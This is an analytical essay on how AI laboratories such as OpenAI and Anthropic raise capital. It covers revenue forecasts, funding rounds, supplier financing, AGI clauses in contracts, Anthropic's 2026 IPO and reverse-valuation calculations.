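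The speed of the forecast growth is less ordinary. Microsoft took fifty years to reach the size OpenAI forecasts, whereas OpenAI had revenue of $1 billion in 2023. The forecast sales to businesses are especially hard to explain as normal software growth. OpenAI expected ChatGPT's business revenue to rise from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, with another $47.5 billion from developers who build on its models. Companies may pay that much only if AI does work they now pay people to do. The Decoder likewise interpreted the 2024 forecast as a plan to put ChatGPT at the centre of much white-collar work.

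If businesses pay a quarter of what AI saves them, OpenAI's $117.5 billion in revenue from businesses and developers would require savings of $470 billion. Assuming an office worker costs $100,000 a year, that equals the pay of 4.7 million workers. Savings on that scale would be a big change in office work, but 4.7 million people are a small part of the world's workforce.

Goldman's forecast for Anthropic goes much further, with about $685 billion of revenue in 2030, including $586 billion from businesses. On the same assumptions, those businesses would save $2.3 trillion a year, equal to the pay of 23 million workers. These savings are about 2% of world output and, spread over four years, would add perhaps half a percentage point to annual growth. If rival developers together sold twice as much as Anthropic, total savings would be around 6% of world output, which could fairly be called transformative.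 So an investor who believes Goldman's forecast and expects Anthropic's rivals to thrive as well is close to expecting transformative AI.

The fact that OpenAI's plan looks ordinary is weak evidence of what its managers or investors privately expect. Finance departments have no accepted way to model an economy in which machines do most of the work, and lenders would probably distrust a forecast based on such a model. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 might still show investors a forecast built on subscriptions and advertising, and treat any gains beyond it as a bonus.

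Investors' response to a missed forecast is more informative. OpenAI gave investors the December figures while it was trying to raise $20 billion. Revenue was ahead of plan, but the company burned far more cash than planned. Dina reports that OpenAI has had to give the investors more time. Investors who cared only about reaching AGI first might have welcomed the extra computing, so the hesitation fits ordinary venture finance better. But AI shares were falling at the time, which would have made any investor more careful.

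### Who makes the forecasts, and why

OpenAI's forecasts tend to become public when it is seeking money or computing capacity. In summer 2025, investors were preparing to buy shares at a valuation of $500 billion. In early 2026, the company was negotiating a round of more than $100 billion, and it prepared the July 2026 presentation for a computing deal. A company seeking such deals has good reason to promise high revenue in 2030, because nobody can check the forecast for years. It has less reason to exaggerate next year's cash burn, although a large burn helps justify asking for a large sum.

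The forecasts may also depend on their audience. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and presented this as restraint. Five months later the presentation for the computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion. Investors were worried about spending, while a supplier would welcome large orders. Stan cautions that the second figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so the broader definition may explain part of the difference.

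Forecasts also directly affect share prices. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, reports that bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic at a multiple of its forecast revenue two years ahead. At a fixed multiple, raising the forecast by 10% raises the valuation by 10%. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, almost three times its annual rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

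Goldman had its own interest in a high forecast. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists it first among the underwriters, the banks that earn a fee for selling the shares. Revenue would have to grow by about 87% a year for two years to get from Anthropic's forecast for 2028 to Goldman's for 2030. Goldman's analysts also expect computing to cost nearly $400 billion in 2030, or 58% of revenue. That is almost the same share as in the first nine months of 2026, so the profits they forecast would come from the company's size, with hardly any gain in efficiency.

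The late date for positive cash flow deserves more weight than the revenue figure because it makes the shares harder to sell. But a late date partly serves Goldman's interest too, since a company that needs outside cash until 2030 will keep paying banks to raise it, and Anthropic plans to borrow.

Outside estimates of losses are sometimes lower than a company's own. Landes's *OpenAI’s $34 Billion Burn* reports that Deutsche Bank projected $143 billion of negative free cash flow for OpenAI through 2029. OpenAI's own forecast from early 2026 implied $218 billion for 2026 to 2029 alone. The bank may hope to work on OpenAI's listing, which would give it some reason to project smaller losses, but it may also have relied on an older company forecast. By contrast, the research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026", though a firm that sells research benefits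 from the attention such a claim attracts.

Even an accurate forecast of OpenAI's cash burn would understate the money at risk. Stan points out that partners pay for many of the data centres OpenAI will use, and that this spending does not appear in OpenAI's free cash flow.

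## Who supplied the capital and on what terms

### Donors and people worried about AI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders and their backers, who included Elon Musk, announced $1 billion in pledges, but by 2019 it had received only about $130 million. Larger models would cost far more than that, so OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would keep anything above that. Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture firm, invested $50 million, so it could receive no more than $5 billion.

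OpenAI warned these investors that it would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning suggests that OpenAI's founders took transformative AI seriously, but it is little evidence of what the investors believed. A cap on returns of 100 times the investment costs an ordinary venture investor almost nothing, since very few investments return that much. The cap matters only to someone who expects the company to take a large part of the world economy, and any investor who expected this was agreeing to leave most of the gain to charity.

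Several of Anthropic's first investors had ties to AI safety philanthropy, which makes their motives clearer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on the dangers of AI for years, led the company's $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another large donor to AI safety, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder gave heavily to similar causes, supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round in 2022. FTX collapsed that year, and its bankruptcy managers later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a state fund from Abu Dhabi.

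The belief that AI could transform or endanger the world probably explains these two rounds better than it explains any later round. Anthropic might not exist without the two, but they raised about $700 million, or 0.6% of the $118 billion that Forge, a marketplace for private shares, counts as Anthropic's total funding before its IPO.

### From venture funds to suppliers and states

Venture firms came next and led the rounds for a while. Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million round in 2023, and Thrive Capital led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. The cloud companies were already providing more. Microsoft had promised OpenAI a total of $13 billion by 2023, and Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

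SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI in about a year, some of it borrowed. Among Gulf state funds, MGX of Abu Dhabi has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

The table lists the main funding rounds of 2025 and 2026 in billions of dollars. Valuations include the new money unless marked. The 2025 and xAI figures come from company announcements and press reports at the time. WTOP (2026) reported Anthropic's February valuation. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026) covered the May round, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

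| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead or largest investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| January 2026 | xAI | 20 | about 230 | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority and others |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 30 | 380 | GIC, Coatue |
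| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, unfinished | 11 so far | 1,250 before the new money | Investors from the United Arab Emirates, Coatue |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, IPO | 93.5 | about 1,500 | Public shareholders |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, private placement | 26 | about 1,500 | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other suppliers |

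The table leaves out sales of existing shares by OpenAI's staff, because the company received none of that money. It also leaves out the IPO of xAI's owner, SpaceX, which raised $86.2 billion in June 2026 for rockets and satellites as well as AI.

### How much came from venture funds?

The rounds in the table total $424 billion. Companies rarely disclose how much each investor paid, but the largest amounts are public. In OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. All other investors together supplied $12 billion.

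| Source, 2025 and 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $60 billion | 14% |
| Cloud and chip companies, where the amount is known | $121 billion | 29% |
| Buyers in Anthropic's IPO | $93.5 billion | 22% |
| Everyone else | $149.5 billion | 35% |

Venture funds therefore supplied at most 35% of the total, and the true figure must be well below that, because "everyone else" also includes state funds, asset managers such as Fidelity, hedge funds and some suppliers whose contributions are unknown. If venture and growth funds provided a third to a half of that 35%, they invested $50 billion to $75 billion, or 12% to 18% of the total. This estimate is rough, partly because firms such as Coatue run both hedge funds and venture funds.

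Venture funds could hardly have supplied much more. American venture firms raised less than $100 billion a year from their own backers in 2024 and 2025, which is less than OpenAI raised in its March round alone. They also had thousands of other companies to fund.

"Venture finance" describes the reasoning behind these investments better than it describes the investors. A pension fund or a state fund can reason like a venture investor, but it can also accept a lower return because it has more money to invest and no ten-year deadline. The chip and cloud companies have a further reason to invest because they sell to the developers.

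### How Amazon's investment in Anthropic works

Supplier finance is easiest to follow with a single payment. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic:

1. Amazon pays $5 billion and receives shares.
2. Anthropic spends the $5 billion on renting chips from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).
3. AWS books $5 billion of revenue. If it keeps 35% after costs, roughly the operating margin it has reported in recent years, it makes a profit of $1.75 billion.
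4. If other investors later pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon also books a gain on the shares it holds.

The profit works as a discount, as it did for Alder's chip maker, so Amazon has in effect paid $3.25 billion for $5 billion of shares.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon put $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion into non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. It had another $15 billion available under a financing agreement. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036.

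Amazon's notes entitle it to a fixed 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors valued at $152.8 billion at the IPO price, 19 times what Amazon paid. At a margin of 35%, the whole $110 billion AWS contract would earn Amazon about $38.5 billion over ten years, a quarter of what the notes are now worth. Amazon may have invested partly to win a customer, but it has made far more as a shareholder.

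These gains also increase the investor's reported profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing for the following quarter in which one investor raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion. An investor receives no cash from such a gain until it sells the shares.

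### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics call such deals circular. They argue that the supplier funds its own sales, which makes its business look stronger, and that the developer appears to have more backing than independent investors would give it. Defenders usually reply that outside customers now pay most of the cost.

The criticism was largely fair for Anthropic until the end of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, customers paid Anthropic less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, so its investors, among the largest of which was Amazon, had to cover the rest.

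In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating expenses, including research and staff. If Amazon provides the remaining $15 billion, it will have invested $25 billion under its 2026 agreements, or 23% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend under its AWS contract. Anthropic would have to get the other $85 billion from customers or other investors.

However, some outside customers are not fully independent of AI investment. They include AI start-ups that pay Anthropic with money from venture funds, and Microsoft, a supplier and shareholder that uses Claude in its office assistant, Copilot. These sales are real, but they could shrink if investors became less keen on AI.

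Amazon's discount also depends on Anthropic renting computers from AWS that it would not have rented there without the investment. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in 2026 that it would surely have rented the computers from someone. The investment may have brought Amazon orders that would have gone to Google or Microsoft, but those companies invested too. Each could be investing mainly to keep its share of Anthropic's orders.

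In a more circular arrangement, Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can't draw the loan in cash. Broadcom would record income from the lease but receive notes promising later payment instead of money. The loan carries 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After four years at 9%, Anthropic would owe $1.43 billion for each $1 billion of rent it had put off.

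Broadcom also supports Anthropic's borrowing from others. A separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Lenders of that portion are relying on Broadcom's ability to pay as well as Anthropic's. They may have lent less, or charged more interest, if they had relied on Anthropic alone.

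In November, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. As Zinner (2026) noted in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Broadcom can now be Anthropic's supplier, lender and shareholder at once. If Anthropic fails, Broadcom could lose an important customer, the unpaid rent, the value of its shares and the money it has guaranteed.

Supplier finance helps explain how Anthropic pays for its expansion, but less about its share price. Most of the buyers in November's share sale had nothing to sell to Anthropic. Suppliers provided 22% of the money raised and paid the same $83 a share as the public.

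### Contract terms that mention AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to use OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft thus agreed to lose access to the technology when transformative AI would make it most valuable. A company that expected AGI soon would have demanded a large discount in return, so Microsoft probably thought AGI was distant or doubted that the board would ever declare it.

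In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. If OpenAI says it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must confirm it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

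Microsoft later bargained for rights that it had given away in 2019, which suggests that it had come to take AGI more seriously. But a careful lawyer would want to remove a term that let the other side end a licence by declaring a loosely defined event, whatever Microsoft believed about AGI. The companies negotiated many terms together, so outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft conceded for this one.

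OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies dropped that condition in April 2026, and the payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. An end date and a cap are normal commercial terms, and they made the contract easier to value for investors who had no opinion about AGI.

Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in early 2026 and paid $15 billion at first. The Information reported that the other $35 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. OpenAI has since postponed its IPO until 2027. Without the $35 billion, OpenAI's $122 billion round comes to $87 billion.

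The condition protects Amazon, so it is not good evidence that Amazon believes in AGI. Even an investor who thought AGI had only a 1% chance would happily sign such a contract. If OpenAI neither lists nor reaches AGI, Amazon keeps its $35 billion. If OpenAI lists, Amazon gets shares that it can eventually sell. If OpenAI reaches AGI and the share price was fixed in March, Amazon can buy at the old price after the most important uncertainty has been resolved.

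### Tranches, notes and exit rights

Most of the large investors have paid in instalments, called tranches, that often depend on a condition.

SoftBank could have cut OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 to $20 billion if OpenAI had not become a more conventional company by the end of the year. Investors in the October 2024 round reportedly had the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not make the same change within two years. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 and removed the caps on investors' profits.

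Investors might have applied this pressure even if they didn't expect enormous profits. A high cap matters only if a company does extremely well, but OpenAI had said that it would set lower caps for later investors, who might have reached them with more typical success. Ordinary shares are also much easier to sell in an IPO.

Rijo reports that up to $30 billion of Google's funding for Anthropic can depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts. Both are business conditions like those in ordinary staged financing, but with larger sums. None of the known conditions at Anthropic ties funding to a scientific advance by a model, which is the test one would expect from an investor who cared mainly about transformative AI.

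Amazon's use of convertible notes also shows some caution. If Anthropic had failed early, Amazon, as a lender, would have had a claim on the company's assets before the shareholders. This protection was probably worth little, because Anthropic rented most of its computers and had few assets to sell. The notes were still a sensible choice for an investor that wanted most of the gain if the company succeeded and a slightly smaller loss if it failed. They also let Amazon invest without acquiring votes that might have attracted regulators' attention.

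Amazon has agreed to limit its stake in Anthropic to 12%. It was already close to that limit, because the notes it held came to about 10% of the company at the IPO price. An investor who was certain that Anthropic would transform the economy would be reluctant to accept the limit. But Anthropic had good reason to insist on it, because it also buys from Amazon's rivals.

Developers hold some of the exit rights. Anthropic rents a large data centre from SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic can therefore stop paying if its sales fall, and SpaceX can take its computers back, perhaps to train xAI's models. Venture investors value the option to stop, and contracts like this one preserve some of it, but Anthropic's contract with AWS commits it for ten years.

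### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026). That total includes 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion, that the banks bought through an option to buy extra shares. Those shares account for the difference between early reports of an IPO of about $81 billion and later reports of $93.5 billion.

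Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised in its initial public offering, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The remaining $2 billion or so went to its seven co-founders, who sold existing shares. They sold only about 0.13% of the company, so the sale is almost no evidence of how confident they are.

The private placement added $26 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) names the buyers as Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, the chip designer AMD and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the other funding it had available for Anthropic from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic might therefore have received some of the new money later anyway.

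The seven suppliers had agreed to spend a fixed sum at whatever price the IPO set. Because the price was above the middle of the original range, they received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74. A buyer who mainly wanted a good return would normally have set a maximum price. However, the suppliers had to buy only if the IPO went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), so other investors had to accept the price too.

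Demand from those other investors was strong, with orders for nearly seven times the number of shares on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Real demand was probably lower than that, because investors in a popular IPO often ask for more shares than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order.

The new shareholders got very little control. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, whatever happens to their financial stake. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The suppliers' shares carry almost no votes. Venture investors usually ask for a board seat so that they can replace managers who spend badly, but Anthropic's public shareholders can only sell their shares.

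Anthropic also asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", a milder version of OpenAI's warning about donations. Few buyers probably took this to mean they should expect no profit. Both companies found plenty of investors despite telling them that profit might come second, which suggests that many people treat such statements as formalities.

The shares fell to about $82 within a week, then rose by about a third in seven days to above $110 on 1 December. Anthropic published no quarterly accounts in those seven days, but it was joining large stock indexes. Buying by index funds, and by traders who anticipated that buying, may explain part of the rise.

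### OpenAI's autumn round

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected, and in October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By the end of October, some investors had reduced their commitments, and OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

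Investors sent OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that put the total at $15 billion. At the start of December, the Financial Times still put it at $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The extra $4 billion may have been promised but not yet paid. In either case, the round was unfinished, and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

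*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained about how fast OpenAI was using cash and how little it told them about its finances. In September, OpenAI had told them that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month earlier. Its operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. By the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, and the company was nearly 20% behind its internal projections for the quarter, though ahead of the plan it had made early in the year.

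This case comes close to testing how investors respond when research goes well but commercial results disappoint. The day before the first $11 billion arrived, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that its engineers had used to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, as Deutscher reported. Investors as a group still offered less money at a lower price, as ordinary venture investors would after weak sales, even though those who cared mainly about transformative AI had reason to be encouraged.

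Other factors complicate the test, because AI shares were falling and Anthropic was selling more than $100 billion of stock at the same time. An investor who wanted to bet on transformative AI could instead buy Anthropic shares, which are easy to sell and come with published accounts. Investors may also have lost trust in OpenAI's figures without changing their minds about its technology. The reduced price was still 47% above the March valuation of $852 billion.

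Supplier finance may have partly motivated the investors who led the round, since OpenAI was negotiating for more computing from the United Arab Emirates while investors from that country were preparing to buy OpenAI shares. OpenAI also presented the round as a "bridge" to an IPO, which appeals to investors who hope to sell within a year or two.

Few new investors without such ties seem to have come forward. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

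## What the valuations assume about future revenue

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares at the IPO paid mostly for profits the company may earn many years from now. Nobody knows how large those profits will be, but an investor can use a reverse valuation to work out how large they need to be for the purchase to pay off.

### Working back from the price

Suppose an investor buys at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and wants a return of 12% a year for ten years. Money that grows by 12% a year multiplies 3.1 times in ten years, so Anthropic must be worth about $4.7 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 25 times its yearly profit, it must earn $186 billion. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after all costs and tax, it needs about $620 billion of revenue. As a formula:

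revenue needed = price × (1 + return)^years / (earnings multiple × profit margin)

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 25% a year for a decade. Revenue has recently grown much faster than that, by 47% in that quarter alone, but the growth would have to last the full ten years. Amazon and Walmart each take in roughly $700 billion a year, and neither has a profit margin close to 30%.

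The multiple of 25 is about the average ratio of price to the coming year's expected profit for companies in the Nasdaq 100 index (Gerut, 2026). Investors usually pay a lower multiple for a company whose fastest growth is over. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value needed in 2036 | Yearly profit | Revenue | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 trillion | $186 billion | $620 billion | 25% |
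| 2% more shares every year | $5.7 trillion | $227 billion | $760 billion | 27% |
| Required return of 15%, not 12% | $6.1 trillion | $243 billion | $810 billion | 28% |
| Profit margin of 20%, not 30% | $4.7 trillion | $186 billion | $930 billion | 30% |
| 15 times earnings, not 25 | $4.7 trillion | $311 billion | $1,040 billion | 31% |
| All four | $7.4 trillion | $493 billion | $2,470 billion | 43% |

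The 2% allows for the dilution of existing holders by shares that Anthropic may issue in future to raise money or pay staff. The $1.5 trillion seems to include the shares it has already promised. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, notes that the company's target before the IPO was "fully diluted", meaning it counted promised shares, and the same number of shares at $83 each comes to about $1.5 trillion.

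Early growth makes a big difference because all later growth builds on it. If Anthropic reaches its own forecast of about $195 billion in 2028, its growth can slow to 16% a year and revenue will still reach $620 billion by 2036. Cape Fear Advisors instead started from revenue and calculated the returns for a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation. It assumed that after the coming year, revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. Anthropic's short history is consistent with revenue of either $82 billion or $193 billion in the coming year. With $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds. The return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year with $193 billion.

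Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a quicker method, a calculator that multiplies 2028 revenue by a profit margin and an earnings multiple. With revenue of $195 billion, a margin of 30% and a multiple of 25, the result is $1.46 trillion, almost exactly the IPO valuation. But that would be the company's value in 2028, so a buyer at the IPO would have earned no return after two years.

OpenAI would have to grow faster to justify its price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would need about $520 billion of revenue under the original assumptions, or growth of 29% a year from its third-quarter level. It would also have to go from an adjusted margin of −109% to a net margin of 30%. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers* reports that the revenue OpenAI must share with Microsoft is capped at $38 billion through 2030, and that OpenAI could not reach positive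 free cash flow without that cap.

### How other valuations compare

PitchBook estimates that Anthropic needs $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. This estimate also assumes a required return of 12%. Anthropic would need the revenue so soon because PitchBook assumed that cash flow would grow by only 3% a year after 2030. An investor who requires a 12% return from a business growing at 3% will pay about 11 times its yearly cash flow (1 / (0.12 − 0.03)), so the company needs $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow by 2030. PitchBook calls its assumption that growth slows to 3% after 2030 conservative for a company that is still growing quickly.

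Under a scaled-up version of PitchBook's method, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. Goldman forecasts $685 billion, near the top of that range, but few other forecasts come close.

PitchBook's base case valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion, below what investors had just paid. The IPO price fits only PitchBook's most optimistic case, $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, which assumes a gross margin of at least 55%. Sacra's figures imply that computing cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, which leaves a gross margin of 42%. PitchBook estimated gross margins the same way, but the true margin is probably higher because some of the computing goes to research.

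Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes valuations of well-known companies, has examined Anthropic twice. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he calculated that a price of $2 trillion would require almost $1.2 trillion of revenue in ten years, assuming a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% required return. The first example's assumptions give a lower figure for the same price, about $830 billion, mainly because Damodaran's figures imply that the company would be worth only 14 times its profit after ten years.

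In October he valued Anthropic himself at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the valuation investors paid three weeks later. He expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74%, according to the Chinese news report *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026). At a tax rate of 25%, that margin would leave the company with about 21% of its revenue after tax, and the table above shows that a 20% margin requires $930 billion in revenue. He also assumed that each extra $3 of yearly revenue would take $1 of investment, or about $310 billion over the decade.

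Damodaran's revenue estimates range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. The worst case would justify a price of about $480 billion, a third of Anthropic's IPO valuation. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) points out that five customers provide a quarter of the company's revenue and that companies may cut spending on AI agents in a recession.

New Constructs, which ridiculed Anthropic's IPO, thinks the company may be worth only $144 billion. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's calculation that Anthropic would have to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a price of $2 trillion. Damodaran's estimate of Anthropic's value is ten times the $144 billion figure, though unlike New Constructs, he had seen the company's prospectus.

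Phalippou, a finance scholar, distrusts the whole exercise because of such differences. He argues that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. This objection is strong against any single estimate of Anthropic's value. It is weaker against a reverse valuation, which only shows what a buyer has to believe to justify the price, though the buyer still has to choose a margin and a multiple.

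Bankers often avoid these choices by looking at what investors pay for similar companies. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the companies used as reference points for Anthropic included Palantir, at 53 times expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare and SpaceX, both at 41.6 times. Anthropic looked cheap beside them at $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue. But if investors have overpaid for Palantir, pricing Anthropic by comparison with it repeats their mistake.

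### When the software market is too small

Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) puts the world software market at roughly $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's $620 billion would be 62% of that. If the market grew by 10% a year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in 2036, and Anthropic would need about a quarter of it. That share would be extraordinary but not unthinkable, since Microsoft's revenue already equals about a quarter of the software market. However, Microsoft also sells cloud computing and games.

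On the same assumptions, a developer priced at $2.4 trillion would need revenue equal to today's entire software market. Anthropic came close to that price on its first day of trading, when it briefly passed $2 trillion (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*). At their November prices, Anthropic and OpenAI together would need $1.14 trillion in revenue, which is more than today's software market and 44% of the projected one. Under all four of the harsher assumptions in the table, Anthropic alone would need almost the entire software market of 2036.

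Anthropic instead put its market at $30 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported, on the view that AI that completes a job competes with the people who do it. Anthropic would need only 2% of that market. But companies preparing to sell shares often make such claims. SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, and Uber reached $6 trillion in 2019 by counting every mile that people travelled by car or public transport. Even if the market is large, other companies may earn the money. Fortune quotes a warning that businesses may turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

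The value that AI creates for its customers is a better limit on revenue, because they won't pay more than they gain. McKinsey once estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of productivity a year, according to Trefis. Anthropic's $620 billion would be 14% to 24% of that. Customers could plausibly pay that much in total, but most of it would have to go to Anthropic.

Damodaran's August slides put the combined price of all companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. With a margin of 20%, these companies would need annual revenue of $5 trillion in ten years to justify that price, more than McKinsey's highest estimate of what AI would be worth to customers. If customers pay a quarter of what AI saves them, the savings would be $20 trillion a year. Savings that large would be transformative, since they would equal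 about a tenth of world output in 2036, assuming output grows by 5% a year including inflation.

Under more generous assumptions, with a required return of 12%, a multiple of 25 and a margin of 30%, the industry would need only about $2.1 trillion of revenue, and the savings would be about 4% of world output. An investor can therefore justify Anthropic's price by expecting the company to win a large ordinary market, but justifying the price of every AI company at once this way is much harder. Many investors may expect the company they backed to win and the others to prove overpriced.

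### Why private valuations can be too high

A private company's headline valuation applies the price of its newest shares to all the others, so it is too high if the newest shares carry better rights.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of Fir, an invented company, with the right to be repaid before anyone else. The headline valuation is $1 billion. Fir is equally likely to end up worth $1.5 billion, which makes the investor's tenth worth $150 million, or $50 million, all of which goes to the investor. The investor receives $100 million on average, so the price is fair if we ignore the time spent waiting for the money. But Fir is worth only $775 million on average, so the headline valuation is 29% too high.

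Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured this effect for 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the terms of each share class in the companies' legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of the companies' value, and 14 were more than double the estimate. Almost half of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion after accounting for the terms. In 30% of the companies, the newest investors would be repaid before all other shareholders. In 15%, they had a guaranteed return if the company held an IPO.

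The study covered companies much smaller than OpenAI. A 48% overstatement would put OpenAI's value at about $845 billion instead of $1.25 trillion, but the true overstatement is probably smaller. A right to be repaid first matters mainly when a company may end up worth less than its investors put in, and OpenAI has raised only a small part of its valuation. A guaranteed return at an IPO could matter more, but the full terms of OpenAI's latest round are not public. Anthropic's IPO price largely avoids this overstatement, because investors normally give up such protections when a company lists.

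### Laboratories with almost no revenue

Some AI laboratories have little or no revenue to base a forecast on. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In June 2026 PitchBook listed it at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion when it was five months old. It had no products and little revenue, according to The Information's *True Value*, and press reports at the time put its valuation at $12 billion.

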